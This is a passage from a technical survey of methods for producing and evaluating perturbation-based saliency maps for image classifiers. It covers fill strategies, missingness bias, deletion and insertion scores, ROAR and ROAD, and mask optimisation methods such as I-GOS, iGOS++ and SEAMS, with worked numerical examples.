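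### What each fill leaves in and what it adds

| Fill | What it leaves in | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or another single colour | The outline of the removed area | Sharp edges, a shape, a suggestive colour |
| The removed region's own mean colour | Its overall colour and brightness | Flat patches |
| A blurred copy of the image | The coarse layout | Little, apart from the blur itself |
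| Random noise | The outline of the removed area | Fine texture that photographs lack |
| Generated content | Whatever the surroundings imply | Plausible objects or background that were not there |

The shape of the removed area can mislead a classifier as much as its colour. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon. Blurring avoids a hard edge, but Dabkowski and Gal point out that it removes little from a picture of a seashore or a mountain range, which is mostly large smooth areas. A good classifier can also infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

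*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels and found that filling each one with its own mean colour hid the least from the classifier. The difference grew as the superpixels became smaller and more uniform. A region of one pixel is already its own mean colour, so the fill changes nothing. Using the average colour of the training images for every region avoids this problem but leaves visible grey patches.

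Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replace removed pixels with what might plausibly have been there. If $R$ is the set of pixels to keep, the score they are after is an average over possible fills,

$$p_c(x_R) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q(a \mid x_R)} \Big[ p_c\big( m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot a \big) \Big],$$

where $q$ is a generative model that completes the image from the pixels in $R$. They compared six fills: the mean colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby pixels, and two neural networks trained to complete pictures. On 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen pixels missing, ResNet gave the correct class a higher probability with the two networks' fills than with the other four. Chang and colleagues consider this a good sign, since random removal should not destroy the object.

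A generative fill can restore the evidence that the removal was meant to delete. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the snow is removed, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again. When the dog is removed, the model fills that gap with snow too, and the husky score may rise. Removal with a generative fill therefore measures what a region contributes beyond what its surroundings already imply. This is reasonable to measure, but it can hide a shortcut in the background.

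Another option is to keep a crude fill, such as black, and train a substitute classifier on masked images so that its training data includes such patches. EVAL-X, a test for learned explainers, uses such a classifier. The map then describes the substitute, which may rely on different pixels than the original classifier does.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs to measure how this affected a ResNet-50's predictions. With a random half of each photograph removed, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture full of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network seemed to be classifying the mask. With only a quarter of the image removed, most new predictions already had little to do with the original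 class. Predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, so loss of evidence cannot be the main cause.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, and it also affects the maps. They ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random ones would.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem by leaving the removed patches out of the input. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, ViT-S, it mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. Because there is no fill, its LIME maps can't depend on fill colour. The method cannot remove anything smaller than a patch, so it does not help with single pixels. Retraining the ResNet with half the patches blacked out also fixed most of the problem for that model, and took about 20 hours on four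 graphics cards.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same bias in a medical setting. Their transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. To measure the bias, let $q_c$ be the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class $c$ and $q'_c$ the share of masked images. The bias is the divergence between the two distributions,

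$$B = \sum_c q'_c \log \frac{q'_c}{q_c}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels half of the intact scans "healthy" and 90% of the masked ones. Then $B = 0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. A value of zero would not prove that masking is harmless, because $B$ would also be zero if masking changed as many labels from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy", leaving the shares the same.

Their remedy adds one linear layer after the unchanged classifier, which turns the logits $z$ into $Wz + b$. They train $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the class predicted for the intact one. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers. The training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. LIME and SHAP maps of brain scans scored better with this correction on a test of whether the top regions suffice for the prediction. However,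 the training target remains "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction may also compensate for real losses of evidence, which a removal method should detect.

### Adversarial masks

A mask can also change the prediction while removing almost nothing. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". After they apply a mask so faint that the picture looks the same, the classifier no longer recognises the cat. This mask is an excellent solution if the optimiser's objective is to destroy the score with the smallest possible mask, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the classifier used to recognise the cat.

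The linear classifier with 150,528 weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ shows how this happens. Let every colour value in the image be 0.5, let the three weights at each pixel share a sign, and let half the pixels have positive weights. With a black fill, a mask value of 0.99 lowers a colour value by 0.005, about one step in an ordinary image file. Applying it only to the pixels with positive weights lowers the score by

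$$75{,}264 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 \approx 3.8.$$

If the score is a logit and the other logits stay the same, this divides the odds of the class by about 43. The average mask value is 0.995, so by that measure the mask removed 0.5% of the image.

Small changes across an image move the logit more easily when the image has more pixels. If weights shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for an image of $d$ numbers, the same 1% dimming moves the logit seven times as far at 224 pixels per side as at 32.

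Coarse masks remove most of this freedom. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 1,024 pixels, and their positive and negative effects largely cancel when they are dimmed together. Dabkowski and Gal recommend enlarging a small mask or penalising differences between neighbouring mask values. They also suggest two fills. One is a blurred copy of the photograph, which is nearly identical to the original in smooth areas, so masking changes little there. The other is a random colour with noise, which makes it harder to tailor a mask to the fill. Chang and colleagues found that a smoothness penalty reduced artefacts further, but that too strong a penalty also erased real signal.

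Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts when they searched for a region whose removal destroys the class score than when they searched for a region that preserves the score when the rest of the image is removed. They suggest that destroying the score is easier because raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes is enough, whereas preserving it requires evidence for one particular class.

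### The deletion and insertion scores

Removal also serves to grade finished maps, including those from gradient methods. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common scores. Rank the pixels by the map, let $R_k$ be the top $k$, and let $\bar R_k$ be the rest. With $f_c$ as the class probability,

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_c\big(x_{\bar R_k}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_c\big(x_{R_k}\big).$$

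A good map makes the probability fall quickly on deletion and recover quickly on insertion. In practice, each step removes or adds many pixels. Danese and colleagues use steps of 1%, or 502 pixels, on a 224 by 224 image.

A small example shows which maps score well. An image has four pixels, all with value 1, and removed pixels are set to 0. The first classifier, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, outputs 1 if either pixel 1 or pixel 2 is kept, while the second, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, outputs 1 only if both are kept. Neither classifier uses pixels 3 and 4.

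| Classifier | Order in the map | Score as pixels go | Deletion | Score as pixels come | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Either is enough | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Either is enough | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Needs both | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
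| Needs both | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

When either pixel is enough for the classifier, insertion cannot distinguish a map that finds both from a map that finds one and ranks irrelevant pixels next. Deletion cannot distinguish these maps when the classifier needs both pixels, so it makes sense to report both scores. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same scores as one with 0.51 and 0.50. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train an explainer directly on the two scores.

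With the same fill, adding the top $k$ pixels to a blank image gives the same picture as removing the bottom $n - k$ from the original. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) concludes that insertion is deletion with the least relevant pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues, however, use a blurred image for insertion and a constant fill for deletion. They chose blur for insertion partly because it gave every method a higher score. In deletion, their aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, which is also what an adversarial mask does. They rejected blur there because blurring small regions does not fool the classifier quickly.

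*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found a probable case of this with Integrated Gradients. Removing its highest-ranked pixels lowered the score faster than removing those ranked highest by any other map, but the decline then stalled. The review linked the early drop to adversarial examples and did not find the same effect with occlusion or layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Grading maps that ignore the classifier

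A useful way to check any score is to apply it to a map that cannot be an explanation. Danese and colleagues included two such maps in their 2026 benchmark, a random ranking and a smooth blob in the middle of the image. On ResNet-50, the random ranking got a deletion score of 0.152 (lower is better), beating occlusion at 0.192 and h-Shap at 0.332. The central blob got an insertion score of 0.576 (higher is better), beating h-Shap at 0.513.

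The random ranking does well on deletion because even a few scattered black pixels badly damage a photograph. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which also used a random control, attributes part of any drop in the score to the isolated pixels themselves and only part to the loss of the information they carried. The blob does well on insertion because it uncovers a connected piece of the picture, usually with some of the object in it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, among real methods too, sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion.

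That paper argues for deletion over insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts from a blank image. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same argument. The argument is sound within limits, but it also favors each paper's own method, which does well on deletion and scores worse than RISE on insertion.

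Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods with 11 fills. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the classifier's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary images. Yet the ranking of methods by deletion changed greatly with the fill, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. They attribute this stability to the blank starting image, which favours whichever map is quickest to restore something the classifier recognises. If they are right, the stability is not evidence that the insertion ranking is correct.

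The best order for deleting pixels depends on the fill even for a linear score $w \cdot x + b$. Replacing $x_i$ with zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$, so the best order follows the product of weight and value. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all achieve this order. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel instead changes the score by an average size of $|w_i|/2$, which doesn't depend on the pixel's value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. With weights of 1 and 3 and pixel values of 0.9 and 0.1, the zero fill ranks the first pixel higher and the noise fill ranks the second higher, and each order is correct for its fill.

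Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among existing fills, where those that removed more information also produced stranger images. With most fills, the classifier made a confident prediction even when the image contained nothing but the fill. They therefore generated a fill for each classifier by searching for an image that brings the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it, and the search may not find the best image.

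Scores from different papers are hardly comparable. For RISE on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.108 and Danese and colleagues report 0.130. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives 0.411, or 0.256 with its own version of the score. On insertion, occlusion scored worse than a random ranking for three of the four networks in *Look at the Variance!*, but better than a random ranking in the 2026 benchmark, by 0.655 to 0.352. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that scores also vary because some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

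### ROAR and ROAD

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images by retraining the network. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top share $t$ of pixels in each image with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network is trained on images with grey pixels, they are no longer unfamiliar inputs at test time. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image did not replace.

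With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.53%. Someone who tested only the original network would have attributed the whole drop in accuracy to missing evidence.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all appeared to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than a random ranking at every share of pixels removed from 10% to 90%, on three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random. A variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients. These two methods are closely related, since the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

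Retraining requires 540 altered datasets with five training runs each, or 2,700 trained networks. The new network may also use different pixels from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can stay high until every copy of a redundant feature is removed. Such redundancy is normal in photographs, where neighbouring pixels repeat one another. They recommend removing several different shares of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

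It probably also explains a bias towards blurry maps. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show the same thing, while removing a compact area removes those neighbours too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the classifier or the data, so the processing could not add information about the classifier. The ROAR results often improved anyway, and blurriness correlated with better results on all three datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported this effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing alone brought its own map level with the two best methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may be due to the shape of the removed areas.

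A constant fill leaves the outline of the removed area visible, and a retrained network can learn to predict the class from that outline. ROAD (remove and debias), introduced in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), makes the outline harder to see by setting each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all of them together as a system of linear equations. With this fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking of methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which saves nearly all of the computation. Song and colleagues found that ROAD, too, gives blurry maps better scores.

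### Cropping and localisation

Dabkowski and Gal avoid the fill altogether by cropping. They draw the smallest rectangle around the salient region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size, and compute

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. A crop with 20% of the area and a probability of 0.8 scores about $-1.4$, while the full image with the same probability scores 0.2. Everything inside the rectangle is untouched photograph, so a faint mask cannot smuggle in a pattern. But a single stray pixel in a far corner stretches the rectangle across the image, and enlarging a crop can distort its proportions.

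Localisation tests compare the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object, so they need no altered images. One common version draws a box around the salient region and counts it as correct if its overlap with the person's box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. Chang and colleagues applied both tests to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small region that preserves the class score when the rest of the image is replaced with a given fill.

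| Map or box | Localisation error (lower is better) | Crop score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Gradient | 52.1% | 0.577 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, best generated fill | 57.0% | −0.021 |
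| Box drawn by a person | 0.0% | 0.392 |

The map with by far the best crop score has almost the worst localisation error. It marks only a small part of the object, which is enough for the classifier to recognise the object but overlaps poorly with a box around the whole. The person's box has perfect localisation but a mediocre crop score. A box placed in the middle of every picture, using no information from the picture or the classifier, locates objects better than the gradient does.

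A map therefore scores well on localisation if it outlines the object, whether or not the classifier uses that object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A faithful map would highlight the road and score lower for it. The network that learned to detect a white square in the corner of car pictures is a more extreme case, since the correct map for it would not highlight the car at all.

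A map's score also depends on how the test is defined. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest pixel falls inside the box a person drew around the object, so the other 50,175 values don't affect the result. In the 2026 benchmark's photographs of industrial defects, RISE put almost none of its map inside the box around the defect, yet it ranked pixels in the defect above nearby ones with probability 0.923, slightly ahead of WaFR's 0.919.

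Localisation becomes more meaningful when the experimenter controls where the evidence is. A mosaic of four photographs fixes the location to a quadrant, and an artificial scene with one target fixes it almost to the pixel. A method that succeeds on these images can find evidence of that kind, but it may not succeed when a classifier uses several overlapping cues in an ordinary photograph.

### Studies with people

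Some studies ask people, the intended readers of saliency maps, for their opinion of them. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* had participants rate maps from ordinary occlusion and from a version modified to cope with unusual images. The modified maps scored higher by 1.91 standard deviations on the quality of the explanation, 2.01 on trust and 1.70 on understanding. These differences in opinion are very large, but participants did not have to predict or correct the classifier's output. A neat outline of the object could therefore earn high ratings even if the classifier had used the background.

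Other studies give participants a task with a right answer. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes two of them. HIVE tests whether maps help people predict the classifier's output. Participants see an image and several explanations and must work out which class the classifier predicted. The true class is hidden, so they cannot rely on knowing what the image shows. A study by Nguyen and colleagues tests whether maps help people catch the classifier's mistakes. Participants see the image, the prediction and a heatmap, and decide whether the prediction is correct.

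Zhao and colleagues studied an earlier step, how people judge whether a map fits an object. They showed people Grad-CAM maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, with different ranges of values visible, and asked whether each map was well aligned with the object. The type of display affected the answers. People accepted maps that spilled over the edges of an object more readily than maps that covered too little of it, and they preferred maps whose values were nearly all high or low.

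These preferences can mislead people in the prediction task. Zhao and colleagues describe a photograph of a beagle on a lawn for which the classifier predicts "grass". If the map covers the dog well, a person will guess "beagle". The error people tolerate most is a map that extends beyond the object, yet the part on the lawn may be the only clue to what the classifier used.

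## Optimising a mask for one image

Random masks test combinations of pixels without any guidance. If the classifier's gradients are available, an optimiser can use them to adjust a single mask step by step. This requires letting each mask value $m_i$ be anything between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1. The class score then changes continuously with the mask, and the chain rule gives its derivative:

$$\frac{\partial f_c(\Phi(x, m))}{\partial m_i} = \nabla_i f_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big) \cdot (x_i - a_i),$$

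where $\nabla_i f_c$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ of the masked image. One forward and one backward pass give all 50,176 derivatives. With a black fill and nothing yet removed, they are the gradient multiplied by the image. Fong and Vedaldi take hundreds of small steps and recompute the derivatives each time, so the search can find evidence that only matters once other evidence is gone.

Unlike an exhaustive search, gradient descent can get stuck. Saturation alone can cause this. On the two-pixel classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, a search that starts from the full image $(1, 1)$ never moves. Fong and Vedaldi start by blurring the smallest central disc that suppresses the score by 99%. The search can then restore pixels that did not need blurring.

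### Fong and Vedaldi's objective

To find a small region whose removal destroys the class probability, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[p_c\big(\Phi(x_\tau, m)\big)\Big] + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert \nabla m_i \rVert_\beta^\beta,$$

where $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by a few pixels, $\nabla m_i$ contains the differences between neighbouring mask values, and the fill is a blurred copy of the image. The mask has only 28 by 28 cells.

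The first term is the class probability after removal. Minimising it alone would favour blurring the whole image, so the second term penalises the area removed. With $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, removing one cell adds 0.0001 to the objective, so (ignoring smoothness) removal lowers the objective only if it reduces the probability by more than that.

The third term, total variation, prevents scattered patterns. With $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$, a removed cell surrounded by kept ones has four edges and adds 0.04 to the loss, 400 times its area penalty. A hundred such cells add 4, compared with 0.4 for a 10 by 10 block. The exponent $\beta = 3$ also favours soft edges. A drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, but the same drop in four equal steps adds only $4 \times (1/4)^3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$. The blurry outlines of these maps therefore come partly from the penalty and are a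 poor guide to where the evidence ends.

The mask's low resolution and the random shifts also help protect against adversarial masks. The software enlarges the mask eightfold and blurs it, which rules out fine patterns. It also shifts the image at random by up to three pixels, so a pattern that works only in exact alignment with the image fails. Fong and Vedaldi show the need for this protection with an example in which a mask using a constant fill left a pole intact and put sharp artificial shapes in the sky instead.

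The search takes 300 steps. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier, and the training photographs for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The method did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the area and smoothness penalties.

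The settings strongly affect the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, changed one setting at a time and found that the maps depended on the blur radius, the number of steps and even the random seed. A wider blur made the maps more scattered. Maps for an adversarially trained classifier were much more stable. Across the methods they tested, average accuracy scores did not reveal this sensitivity, so a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a particular map is reproducible.

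### Fixing the area

Fong and Vedaldi's objective adds a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* removes this problem by choosing the area in advance. For a share $a$ of the image, it looks for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \text{area}(m) = a} z_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. This keeps the best region of a given size instead of removing one.

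To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros and ones. Suppose a mask of four pixels has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the target area is 50%. The sorted values are $(0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9)$, the target is $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.22. The penalty is zero only if two pixels are fully kept and the other two fully removed. It also has a weight, which is so large that its exact value hardly affects the result.

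The method makes the mask smooth by placing a soft-edged disc at each point of a coarse grid, scaling it by the value there, and taking the largest value where discs overlap. This keeps a single 1 among zeros at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would reduce it.

The search takes 1,600 steps for each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, or 9,600 steps in total. The final map is the smallest mask whose score reaches that of the full image. It can therefore show that the best 10% of one image is enough while another needs 40%, which the earlier penalties could not show directly. The disc size, the blur and the list of areas still affect the result. The claim that no smaller mask would be enough also depends on the search having found the best smooth mask at each size.

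For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, a larger area never gave a lower score than a smaller one, as long as both were below the final area. If the test used the same six areas, this is only weak support for the idea that classifiers accumulate evidence steadily, because an image whose final area is 5% or 10% has at most one smaller area and passes automatically with nothing to compare.

### Local optima and two-sided objectives

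*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) introduces I-GOS, which is meant to keep the search from getting stuck. The empty mask, which removes everything, brings the score close to zero, so it roughly solves the problem for the score term alone. I-GOS therefore averages the derivatives along the line from the current mask to the empty mask at each step, as Integrated Gradients does for images. In the two-pixel example, the derivatives are zero at the full image but positive once both mask values drop below a half. Their average is therefore positive, and the search moves towards removing both pixels unless the area penalty is too high.

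I-GOS needs only 10 to 20 steps, with 20 points on the line at each. On a 224 by 224 mask it took 6 seconds per image, compared with 17 for Fong and Vedaldi's method at up to 500 steps. It also did better on both removal scores with ResNet50:

| Mask size | Fong and Vedaldi, deletion | Fong and Vedaldi, insertion | I-GOS, deletion | I-GOS, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.042 | 0.585 |
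| 28 by 28 | 0.115 | 0.556 | 0.106 | 0.599 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.226 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.663 |

Finer masks do better on deletion (lower is better) and worse on insertion (higher is better). Qi and colleagues point out that insertion favours coarse masks because each step reveals a larger piece of the picture. Another of their experiments shows that adversarial masks also contribute to the worse insertion scores. Removing the smoothness penalty from a 224 by 224 mask for VGG19 made the mask slightly better at breaking the prediction (deletion fell from 0.034 to 0.031) but much worse at finding pixels that support it (insertion fell from 0.525 to 0.371).

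Even with the penalty, I-GOS masks tend to break up important features without covering them. *iGOS++* (2020) therefore optimises the mask so that removing the region destroys the score and keeping only that region preserves it. It also multiplies the smoothness penalty between neighbouring pixels $i$ and $j$ by roughly $\exp(-(x_i - x_j)^2/\sigma^2)$, so changes in the mask are penalised heavily within an area of uniform colour and lightly at an edge in the photograph. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), these changes raised insertion at 224 by 224 from 59% to 72%. The new penalty also draws the mask's outline towards visible edges, which makes the map look more precise whether or not the classifier uses those edges.

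Fine masks can reveal features that coarse maps miss. A network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19 sometimes relied on a letter printed in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the chest, but iGOS++ highlighted the letter. When the researchers blurred everything except the letter, the network still classified the image as COVID-19. Removing the printed characters from the data made the classifiers generalise much better.

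### SEAMS

Trędowicz and colleagues introduced SEAMS in July 2026. It searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output $g$ of the network. This can be a class probability, the vector that summarises the whole image, or the vectors for all its patches. SEAMS minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_A\Big[\big\lVert g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x) \big\rVert^2\Big] + 2\alpha,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the masked image, $A$ is a random alteration and $\alpha$ is the mask's budget. Since the aim is to match the original output, the mask gains nothing by raising a class probability above its original value. That removes one incentive to create artificial objects, such as the barn in the example from Kolek and colleagues.

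The mask has one value per pixel and no smoothness penalty. Each pixel has an unrestricted number $\ell_i$, which SEAMS converts as follows:

$$u_i = \log(1 + e^{\ell_i}), \qquad m_i = \min\left(1,\ \alpha\, \frac{u_i}{\text{mean}(u)}\right).$$

Suppose four pixels have $u = (3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. The mean of $u$ is 1, so the mask is $(0.75, 0.125, 0.075, 0.05)$. If the first value of $u$ grows to 9, the mean rises to 2.5 and the mask becomes $(0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02)$. Keeping more of one pixel leaves less for the others, and mask values above 1 are wasted. This trade-off pushes most mask values close to 0 or 1. The optimiser also adjusts $\alpha$, starting from 0.25.

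The fill has two parts. One is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and the other is a distractor, the same photograph after random rotation, swirling, recolouring and cutting out of rectangles. Each pixel of the masked image is a mixture:

$$\tilde x = m \odot x + m'' \odot x_{\text{dist}} + (1 - m - m'') \odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad m'' = \min(1 - m,\ \alpha).$$

The distractor is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring, but its share of a removed pixel is only $\alpha$. For class probabilities, the final budget $\alpha$ averaged 0.017 for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and 0.012 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. The distractor therefore ends up supplying less than 2% of the fill on average, and almost all the rest is blur.

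SEAMS runs for 2,000 steps, each with four new distractors, and takes about 40 seconds per image. At every step it also crops, rotates, flips and recolours the masked image at random while leaving the target output unchanged. These random changes serve the same purpose as Fong and Vedaldi's small shifts and probably have some of the effect of a smoothness penalty.

The weight of 2 on the budget still determines how much confidence is lost. Because the error is squared, lowering a probability from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss, the same as increasing the budget by 0.5% of the image. If the original probability is only 0.3, losing it completely adds 0.09, so a budget above 4.5% always gives a higher loss than a budget of zero.

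### How well SEAMS keeps the evidence

With grey in place of missing pixels, SEAMS scored 0.822 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion for ViT-S/16, and 0.775 and 0.258 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The comparison with other methods used ViT-B/16 with different settings (500 steps and the median of three masks). In the table, the first test removes the least important pixels first, and the other two use ROAD's fill, which estimates removed pixels from their neighbours.

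| Method | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Class probability with the top 10% kept | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2% | 39.7 | 49.4 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8% | 27.4 | 21.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7% | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| *DAVE* | 61.9 | 56.4% | 64.7 | 1.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0% | 51.2 | 1.2 |

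SEAMS also had the best insertion score in this comparison, 64.9 against 57.7 for *DAVE*. This adds little evidence, because insertion with the same fill is almost the same test as the one in the first column.

SEAMS looks only for a set of pixels that is enough for the classification, and it does well on tests of whether the kept pixels are enough. As one would expect, iGOS++ clearly beats it on tests that remove the most important pixels first. In photographs with several strawberries or computer monitors, SEAMS often marked only one or a few of them.

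The second column needs particular caution because ROAD's fill can reconstruct much of the picture from scattered pixels, but not from a compact region. In a separate test on ViT-S/16, keeping the top 10% of a random ranking preserved a class probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS, 28.3% for Integrated Gradients and 13.5% for a box in the centre. Some of SEAMS's lead over the smooth extremal perturbations may therefore come from the fill.

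More optimisation also lowered this score, from 79.6% at 50 steps to 73.1% at 500 steps on 100 images. Longer runs concentrate the mask on fewer pixels, so much of the top 10% has values near zero, and the order of those pixels means little. SEAMS is better at choosing a small set of pixels than at ranking all the pixels in an image.

The sets are sufficient only together with the blurred surroundings. For ten images, the average class probability was 0.934 with a blurred fill and 0.682 with a grey one. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.932 to 0.341.

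### Different networks, different masks

Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five random seeds on each network. Masks for the same image and network had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the network and the output being preserved. Between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.33. For masks that preserve class probabilities, the overlap as a share of the combined area was about 0.6 within a network and 0.13 between networks. Two masks of the same size would therefore share about three quarters of their pixels within a network and less than a quarter between networks.

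They conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence. The seeds rule out chance in the optimisation as the main cause, but another of their experiments complicates the conclusion. They tested each network's masks on the other network, with 10% of the pixels kept. Masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny preserved 60.3% on ViT-S/16, slightly more than the 58.8% from ViT-S/16's own masks. Masks made for ViT-S/16 preserved 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 67.7% from ConvNeXt-Tiny's own. Pixels that suffice for one network therefore often suffice for the other. The search may find different sufficient sets for the two networks even if both could use either set.

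In a randomisation test, masks from a trained network and from a copy with random weights had a correlation of 0.278, about the same as between the two trained architectures. Their overlap was only 0.042, much lower than between the trained architectures. The maps clearly depend on training, but correlation alone would not have shown that masks from the two trained networks are more alike than masks from a trained and a random network.

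### One image at a time

Every step of these methods runs the classifier itself on an altered version of the image. Anyone can check the result by applying the mask and reading the new score, as the researchers did with the X-rays. The methods are slow, though. At 49.4 seconds per image, SEAMS would take about four weeks to explain the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics card. The methods also need gradients, and I-GOS usually fails when the classifier is wrong or its confidence is below 1%.

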